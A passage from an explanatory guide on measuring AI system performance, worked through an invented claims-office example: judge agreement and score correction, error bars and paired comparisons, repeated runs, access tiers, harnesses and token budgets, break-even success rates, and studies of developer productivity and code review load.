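of the drafts. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the judge achieves. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the drafts deserve the same verdict. The system completed 5 of the 30 liability files, so a judge that failed every draft would agree with the experts on 25 of them, or 83%, but have a kappa of 0.

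What counts as an acceptable kappa depends on how closely experts agree with one another. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which used a judge to assess automatically written literature surveys, the average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts, so the judge was nearly as close to the experts as they were to each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), kappa between people was 0.80, so a judge at 0.65 would have agreed with people noticeably less than they agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues measured plain agreement instead and found that their automated grader matched experts 66% of the time, while experts matched one another 71% of the time. The claims office should have two senior assessors grade the same drafts independently before it decides whether 0.70 is acceptable.

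The measured agreement also depends on how the office combines the experts' verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A supplier could accurately quote the higher figure, even though agreeing with any one expert is a very easy test.

An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on seven criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' average kappa was 0.66, but the values for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In the claims office, a judge might be excellent at spotting a wrong clause but poor at noticing a missing document. The office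 can keep using it to check clauses and have people check for missing documents.

Choosing the judge from a public ranking is risky. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement, to which the paper attributes such gaps, can explain only part of this one. With a one-in-three chance of agreeing, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties.

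The tests also showed that a judge can be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs (reliability 0.992), yet it favoured answers in one position by about 69% to 31%. If the office uses a judge to compare two drafts, it should run each comparison in both orders. The tests covered models released up to March 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. Current judges may do better, but the office still has to check this on its own drafts.

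### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The judge in the invented example passes 50% of the drafts although only 45% deserve it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for this with two numbers from the agreement table. Sensitivity is the share of good drafts that the judge passes, here 48/54 = 0.889. Specificity is the share of bad drafts that it fails, here 54/66 = 0.818. Then

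corrected score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge later passes 70% of a new system's drafts, the corrected score is (0.70 + 0.818 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.818 − 1) = 73%.

The judge overstated the first system's score and understates this one's because it makes two kinds of error. Passing bad drafts raises the score, and failing good ones lowers it. The first error has more effect when most drafts are bad, and the second when most are good. With these error rates, the two cancel out at a true score of 62%. An improvement from 45% to 90% would appear as a rise from 50% to 82%, so an office that tracked progress with this judge would see only 32 of the 45 points.

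The correction adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. For the new system, it gives 73% plus or minus about 15 points, nearly twice the margin the office would have if experts had graded the same 120 drafts. To reduce the margin, the office needs more drafts that both the experts and the judge have graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate judge and an unlimited supply of test results, it takes about 200 such drafts to get an interval less than 10 points wide.

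The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new system's drafts. Those rates may change, because a stronger system could write more convincing wrong answers. Experts should grade a fresh sample whenever the office tests a new system.

### How far chance could move the score

Even with perfect grading, the 120 files are only a sample of the claims the office handles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger set and applies standard sampling theory. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such draw to another. For a success rate p on n tasks it is

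SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/120) = 0.045

or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from roughly 36% to 54%. If the office needs a success rate above 40% for the system to pay for itself, this test cannot settle the question.

By the same formula, METR's 68% baseline has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, because it is based on only 47 repairs. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. A rough recalculation using the two ends of that interval puts the adjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers anywhere from 16 to 30 points, rather than at exactly 24.2.

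The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If a single storm produced several of the office's files, and they all depend on the same clause, the system will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. In the extreme case, where the files form 60 pairs and both files in a pair always have the same result, the office has only 60 independent observations, and the margin grows from 8.9 points to 12.6. Miller gives a formula for such clusters. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Such underestimates appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

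### Comparing two systems on the same files

A rival system completes 44 of the office's 120 files, or 36.7%. The first system is ahead by 8.3 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of files, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.0454² + 0.0440²) = 0.063

The difference would then be 8.3 points plus or minus 12.4, which is compatible with the rival being better.

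But this calculation doesn't account for the fact that both systems worked on the same files. Some files are hard for any system, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores. Evaluators should therefore compare the systems' results file by file.

| Invented results | Rival succeeds | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| First system succeeds | 36 | 18 |
| First system fails | 8 | 58 |

The 94 files on which both succeed or both fail show no difference between the systems. The evidence comes from the other 26. With b = 18 files that only the first system completes and c = 8 that only the rival completes, the paired standard error is

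√([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n) = √([0.2167 − 0.0069]/120) = 0.042

The margin falls to 8.2 points without a single extra test, and the interval now runs from 0.1 to 16.5 points.

That interval only just excludes zero, so the office should not make much of it. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare agents on the same tasks, uses only the files on which the results differ. If the systems were equally good, each of those 26 files would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the exact version of the test gives about a 7.6% chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 in either direction. The office has some evidence that the first system is better, but a lower price or better security from the second could reasonably outweigh it.

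Before running a comparison, the office can work out whether it has enough files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, Miller's formula requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

V is the variance of the difference on a single file, about 0.21 here. With 120 files, the office can reliably detect differences of about 12 points. To detect a difference of 5 points, it would need about 660 files. An office that cannot assemble that many will not be able to rank systems that are close together.

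### Running each file more than once

Models generate text partly at random, so a system may pass a file in one run and fail it in the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A single run does not show how often results change between runs on the office's files.

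Two measures describe success over repeated attempts. For a single file that the system completes with probability p, and k independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because customers need an agent that works every time. To get a figure for the whole suite, the office calculates the measure for each file and then averages over the files. It should not put the overall 45% success rate into the formula, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across the files.

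| Invented pattern over 120 files | Average | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 files always pass, 66 never do | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 36 always pass, 36 pass half the time, 48 never do | 45% | 31% | 59% |
| Every file passes 45% of the time | 45% | 2% | 95% |

All three patterns would produce about 54 successes in a single run, but they lead to different decisions. If the same 54 files always pass, the office may be able to work out what they have in common and give the system only claims of that kind. If every file passes 45% of the time, no such group exists. The regression suite, made up of files the system passes every time, would have 54 files under the first pattern and about two under the last.

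Published results suggest that real systems fall between the extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success on each attempt, only 2% would have succeeded all eight times. If the same tasks had succeeded every time, the figure would have been 61%. These tasks resemble some office work, since the agents handle orders and returns for a simulated customer while following policy rules (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

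The office has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a file succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that a file passes in three runs out of five. There are ten ways to choose two of those runs. Both succeed in three of them, so pass^2 is 0.3. Both fail in one, so pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, which is too high on average.

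For the claims office, a high pass@5 is of little use. Reading five drafts to find the good one would take 75 minutes, at 15 minutes each, which is longer than doing the assessment from scratch. The measure is more useful to programmers, who can run automatic tests on every attempt. The ordinary average indicates how many drafts the office can use, since the system will write one per claim. pass^k matters for fairness, because two customers with the same damage and the same policy should get the same answer.

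Repeated runs also make the average more precise, but only up to a point. With five runs of 120 files, the safe way to calculate the standard error is to average the five results for each file and use the 120 averages. Treating the 600 results as independent, with n = 600 in the formula, would give a standard error of 2.0 points. But if the same files pass in every run, the extra runs add no information and the true figure is still 4.5 points.

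Miller works through a case in which the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks. Five runs would take the senior assessors 150 hours to grade. The office could instead have them grade the first run and a sample of the other four, and use the model judge to grade those four in full. Once the office knows which files pass consistently, further expert time is better used on new files than on more repeats.

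## Choosing which version of the system to test

The claims office's margin of error doesn't account for the possibility of testing the wrong version. Developers often sell one model in several forms, and buyers can change each form's settings. These choices can shift the score by more than the 9 points either way that chance could explain in a test of 120 files. The office should therefore choose a version before its senior assessors spend 30 hours grading drafts.

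### Free, paid and restricted access

An access tier is the version of the system that a given user can use. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes a hierarchy from free users through paying and "power" users to the few who try new models before release. In mid-2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a little over 50 million of them, or roughly 6%, paid for it.

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that many people had formed their view of AI from free or outdated versions, while those who paid for the newest coding agents had seen something very different. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's post and gave the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model than users might expect. When he asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, it answered April 2024. A model's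 account of itself is weak evidence, but if the answer was right, a manager who tried AI through voice mode was judging a model about two years out of date.

Karpathy also thought the gap depended on the type of work, with the fastest progress in technical fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers see the most commercial value. The claims office should therefore expect a paid version to be better than a free one, but it cannot assume that coverage assessments will improve as much as code.

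New models also reach the tiers at different times. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and said that paying ChatGPT customers and API users would get it next. Access can end without warning. Axios reports that Anthropic's model Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of US export controls. An office that depends on one model should also test the model it would switch to during an interruption.

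### One model with different safeguards

Two tiers can share the same model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block some requests about biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same knowledge can help or harm.

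Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that a system carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The model, harness and reasoning effort were the same, so the safeguards are the most likely cause. Some of the tasks involve computational biology. An insurer's files would rarely involve fields like that, so the claims office would probably lose less than five points. It should still check which version a published score belongs to, because most rows in the system card's summary give a single figure for both.

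Safeguards can change after release while the model stays the same. When a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, the previous version, flags a request, the system switches to a less capable model to answer it. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests. It later announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The update made switches far rarer on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means.

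The claims office handles liability claims from injured visitors, and those files often contain medical reports. If the office had tested Fable 5 before the update, the weaker model might have written some of the liability drafts. The office could not have learned this from the 5% average over all sessions, because the switches would have been concentrated in a few kinds of file. It should record which model answered each request, and rerun the files that contain medical evidence when the provider announces a change.

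### Reasoning effort and tools

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they write out before answering. The highest setting is usually the slowest and most expensive, but it does not always score best. On the coding test CursorBench, Fable 5.1 rose from 68.0% at medium effort to 73.4% at maximum effort. On FrontierCode, another coding test, it scored highest at medium effort. Anthropic explains that at higher settings the model solved more problems but also made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and FrontierCode counts any change outside the task as a failure. Instructing the model to be brief reduced these changes.

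The claims office's system might show the same pattern, making better decisions at high effort but also giving customers advice they didn't ask for. The office should test at least two effort settings. If the higher setting introduces a new fault, the office should check whether adding a sentence to the prompt fixes it before rejecting that setting.

Tools matter more for some tasks than for others. They raised Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, from 60.9% to 65.0%. A coverage assessment depends on the exact wording of one customer's policy, so a system that cannot open the policy archive would probably lose far more than four points.

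### How a harness changed scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what OpenAI found when it investigated why.

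The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old material to make room for new. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

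OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that it leaves such settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between providers fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with and without them. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the scores and the cost of each full run.

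| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores differ by 36 points. Effort changed the score a lot in the Standard harness and very little in the other. Maximum effort was also the cheapest of these four settings in both harnesses, so an office that lowered the effort to save money could have paid more for a worse result.

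Some press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that these scores come from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is a better measure of the improvement in the model.

ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model works with the features its provider designed for it. A claims office that buys a finished product will usually get those features. An office that wrote its own harness for an older model may not, and should check the transcripts for signs that the system keeps working out the same policy terms again. Lacking these features would probably affect claims less than ARC-AGI-3,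 where a system has to learn each game over many moves.

### How the token budget changes a score

Token budgets are easy to overlook because many reports omit them. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found no token budget in 42. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team also measured how much the token budget matters.

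Their main experiment used three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six attempted tasks from five benchmarks in the same simple harness. The team also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

McFadyen and colleagues gave the models more room to work than most evaluators do. On the five main benchmarks, a model could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt. When the model's working text reached 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the harness ended the attempt if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself.

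Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation after each answer that the harness had saved it. In the other, feedback showed whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended once the model gave a fully correct answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the study's level. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the top of the range.

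| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
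| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the two conditions combined, the larger budget added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and roughly 0 to 1 on the other three benchmarks. The FrontierMath gain is the less certain of the two because it comes from only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is fewer than two extra problems. Some of the newer models may also have seen these public problems in training.

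McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a system can use them to search, or to revise or check its work. That would explain why HealthBench scores barely moved even though the token budget rose more than 600-fold. Coverage assessment falls in between, because a system can search the file and reread the policy, but no program can confirm that its decision is right. The office will therefore have to measure for itself how much extra tokens help.

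The study found small gains on coding because it started from token budgets at the top of the usual range, 7.3 million for one software benchmark and 16 million for the other. Most of the improvement came at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post that accompanies the study, starts near the bottom of the range and reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

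The 25% is also probably a relative increase. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points raised the average score to about 62%. That is a relative increase of about 23%, close to the 22% that the post gives for mathematical and academic tasks. If the coding figure is also relative, it represents about 13 points. The two results are compatible, since an evaluator who stops a coding system after 50 steps may miss a large gain, but one who allows 250 captures nearly all of it.

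### Small budgets can hide progress

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens any system had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens and a one-hour task needed millions. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

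The token limit changes estimates of what the leading models can do. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the same models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

The budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.8 months in tests with a small budget, for example, it would double every 3 months with the larger one. Over a year, it would grow almost sixfold with the small budget and sixteenfold with the larger one.

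The trends differ because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks that older ones could not on all six benchmarks they studied, solved tasks within their reach more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on four. A token limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore stop this year's model on the tasks where it has improved. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing successive models over the same wide range of token budgets.

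AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The claims office should rerun its regression suite after an upgrade even if the average score has gone up.

### Do feedback and repeated attempts flatter the system?

An experienced assessor might object that the study's conditions are unrealistic, because a system that drafts coverage assessments never gets feedback on whether its draft is correct, and nobody will read 999 versions.

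The attempts without feedback test the first part of this objection. On FrontierMath, the gain from a larger budget was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Feedback therefore explains nearly half of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam and very little of it on FrontierMath.

The second part is stronger. Even when models received no feedback, the study counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. In an office, somebody would have to identify the correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored these attempts using only the first answer or only the last. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception, because models that found a correct fix kept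 it. The team reports that its findings about larger budgets held under all three scoring rules. An office can therefore accept that extra tokens help on some tasks without expecting to match the study's success rates.

Counting the best of several answers can also inflate scores when a model is the judge. On HealthBench, counting the best answer instead of the first raised the success rate by about 14 points. The judge's marks there often differed from those of stronger judges, though they were too high about as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but keeping only the highest mark favors answers that the judge marked too high. Part of the 14-point gain may therefore be judging error.

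Evaluators can also split one budget among several independent attempts. At the study's full budgets, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. Splitting the budget added only 3 points on FrontierMath, and newer models generally benefited less.

A test can fairly give the system any feedback it will also have in use. A coding system that will have automatic tests, for example, should also have them during its evaluation. The claims office has no program that recognises a correct decision, but it could build one that checks whether a quoted clause appears in the policy. If the office plans to use that check in practice, it should include the check in the test and then grade only the draft that an assessor would receive.

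### Drawing a capability curve

A capability curve plots a system's success rate against its token budget. The office does not need a separate test for each budget. It can set one very high limit, run every file, and record how many tokens the system had used when it delivered its draft. A draft that took 300,000 tokens would not have been ready at 200,000. For N files, the success rate at a budget of t tokens is

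S(t) = (number of acceptable drafts finished within t tokens) / N

This shortcut fails if the system is told its limit and works faster when the limit is low. The office then has to run the files separately at two or three limits.

In the invented example, the supplier's standard plan stops each attempt at 200,000 tokens, and the 45% comes from a test under that plan. AISI's results, which come only from programming and cybersecurity, suggest that an hour's work could need millions of tokens. The office therefore reruns the files with a limit of 3.2 million tokens per attempt.

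| Token budget per file (invented) | Files completed out of 120 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 24 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 39 | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 54 | 45% |
| 400,000 | 63 | 52.5% |
| 800,000 | 69 | 57.5% |
| 1.6 million | 72 | 60% |
| 3.2 million | 72 | 60% |

If the curve is still rising at the last budget tested, the limit has cut off work that the system could have completed. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget B:

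slope = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the curve counts as flat if the slope is below 1. At 200,000 tokens the office's slope is (45 − 32.5)/0.301, or about 42, so the standard plan stops the system while its score is still rising. At 3.2 million tokens the slope is 0.

The threshold of 1 is too strict for a single run of 120 files, because one additional success in the last doubling would add 0.83 points to the score and give a slope of 2.8. With five runs of each file, one additional success out of 600 would give a slope of about 0.6. An office that can run each file only once should treat one or two additional successes in the last doubling as uncertain evidence and look at why the failed attempts ended.

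The reasons attempts stopped are a useful second check. In the study's tests without feedback, about a third of the attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, so a higher limit might have helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% ran out, and the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. In the invented example, 30 of the 66 failures under the standard plan ended at the limit, and in the other 36 the system delivered a bad draft. A higher limit could help only the first 30, and it turned 18 of them into successes.

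A flat curve can still mislead. A limit on time or steps can flatten it while plenty of tokens remain. A curve that is flat near zero may also rise at larger token budgets. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens on AISI's 20-hour network attack would have recorded no complete successes and might have concluded that more tokens wouldn't help. A plateau also applies only to the harness in which it was measured, since a harness that discards the model's reasoning could lower the score at every budget.

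### Testing two configurations

The office should test both the configuration it would deploy, including its safeguards and access tier, and the best configuration it can obtain. The latter uses the strongest model the office can buy, the provider's recommended harness and settings, every relevant tool, and a budget large enough for performance to level off.

Changing every setting at once takes less testing than starting with one setting at a time. If the best configuration does no better than the deployment configuration, the office can stop there. If it does better, the office can restore the original settings one by one to find out which mattered. In the invented example, only the token budget made a difference larger than chance could explain, and the best obtainable score was 60%.

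| Question | Result that answers it | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| How many drafts could assessors approve under the standard plan? | Deployment configuration | 45% |
| Is a more expensive version worth buying? | The difference between the two | 15 points |
| Which files should count as unsolved? | Best obtainable configuration | 48 of 120 |
| Is a new model better than the last one? | Capability curves for both, over the same budgets | Not yet known |

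Each additional success saves an assessor 60 minutes of work, and the 15-minute review takes place either way. Raising the success rate by 15 points therefore saves an average of 9 minutes per claim. In the example, the supplier charges more for the higher limit than that time is worth, so the office keeps the standard plan. It plans its workload on a 45% success rate, because assessors will not have the version that achieved 60%. It would be wrong to tell the board that AI cannot do the other 55% of assessments, since 18 of those 66 files failed only because the plan stopped the system too soon. Lower token prices could make those 18 files worth attempting without any improvement in the model.

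McFadyen and colleagues describe their results, including the 60%, as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple harness and did not tune it to each benchmark. A claims office with a few weeks for testing will also miss some improvements, and it cannot test models that developers have not released.

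## Checking the score against results in use

A success rate of 45% could save the claims office time or waste it, depending on how long reviews take and what happens to the bad drafts. Before anyone uses the system on a live claim, the office can work out the success rate it needs. It then has to check whether the results on live claims match the calculation.

### The success rate at which the system saves time

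An assessor reviews every draft, which takes r minutes. With probability p the draft is good and the work ends there. If the draft is bad, the reviewer usually notices and does the assessment from scratch, which takes H minutes. But reviewers miss a share m of the bad drafts, and each one they miss costs the office L, expressed in minutes of staff time. The expected time per claim is

T = r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

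In the invented example, r = 15, H = 60, m = 0.1 and L = 600. A bad draft therefore costs 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 114 minutes on average, on top of the review. At a success rate of 45%,

T = 15 + 0.55 × 114 = 77.7 minutes

which is about 18 minutes more than doing the work without the system. At 70%, T would be 49.2 minutes and the office would save about 11. The break-even success rate is the value of p at which T equals H:

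p* = 1 − (H − r) / [(1 − m)H + mL] = 1 − 45/114 = 60.5%

The best configuration the office could obtain scored 60%, so it would not quite break even, and the supplier charges extra for it. The higher token limit saves 9 minutes a claim if the office counts only repeated work, and 17 if it also counts missed errors, but even saving 17 minutes only cancels the loss.

The 600 minutes come from the costs in the office's list of work. If people keep handling liability claims, an uncaught wrong decision costs about £1,180 on average. Roughly half of the faults that reviewers miss are wrong decisions, and the rest, such as a wrong clause number, cost almost nothing. A missed fault therefore costs about £590 on average, or roughly 600 minutes of staff time at the office's rate of £1 a minute. If the system handled liability claims too, L would be about 1,560 minutes and the break-even rate 79%. Excluding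 those claims raises the system's success rate only from 45% to 46.5%, so the office keeps using 45%.

The threshold moves a long way when m or L changes.

| Share of bad drafts that reviewers miss | L = 300 minutes | L = 600 minutes | L = 1,200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 37.5% | 48% | 62% |
| 10% | 46% | 60.5% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 73% | 84% |

If reviewers caught every bad draft, the current system would save 12 minutes a claim, so improving review may help more than improving the model. At a 45% success rate, cutting the share of errors that reviewers miss from 10% to 5% would justify spending up to 15 more minutes on each review, but the office would still be better off without the system.

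The most important thing the formula omits is that assessors make mistakes too. If a share e of their assessments contain an uncaught error, an assessment without the system costs H + eL, and so does redoing a bad draft. The break-even rate then falls to 47% if e is 5%. If e is 10%, it falls to 37.5%, and the present system would be worth using. The office treats 60.5% as a cautious threshold until it has audited its past decisions.

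The formula also leaves out the supplier's price, the cost of setting up the system and training staff, and any change in how long customers wait. It assumes that reviewers never reject a good draft, which would make the system look better than it is, and that they can't reuse part of a bad one, which would make it look worse. It treats r and m as fixed, but reviewers with too many drafts to read may hurry.

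### What happened when programmers used AI at work

Estimates of how much AI helps programmers vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists randomised trials in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. It also cites METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, and a public-sector study that found no significant change.

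One study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product.

The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The increase was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use.

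Even this estimate is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so people who were already productive may have used them more. The average gain over all the months after adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company also had many new code repositories and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

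That last result may help explain METR's slowdown, since the developers in METR's trial also worked on mature code. They used older tools too, and a short trial would miss gains that take months to appear. METR's random assignment makes it clearer that AI caused the change, while He and colleagues' data are more recent. The claims office can learn from both studies how long a trial should last and what to count, but it can't apply either study's percentage to its own work.

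The number of pull requests is a poor measure of what the extra code achieved. One team checked whether developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 changed lines. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. These results are evidence against developers gaming the target, but they don't measure the value of the code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) covers a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which coding activity rose far more than software releases did.

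### When reviewers cannot keep up

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target counted only merged changes, so it did not measure any of these shifts in review.

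*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure in code review, where people cannot keep up with the growing volume of AI-assisted code, and warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews. It also reports that some programmers see human review as the bottleneck and want to remove it, while others think people must stay involved at every step.

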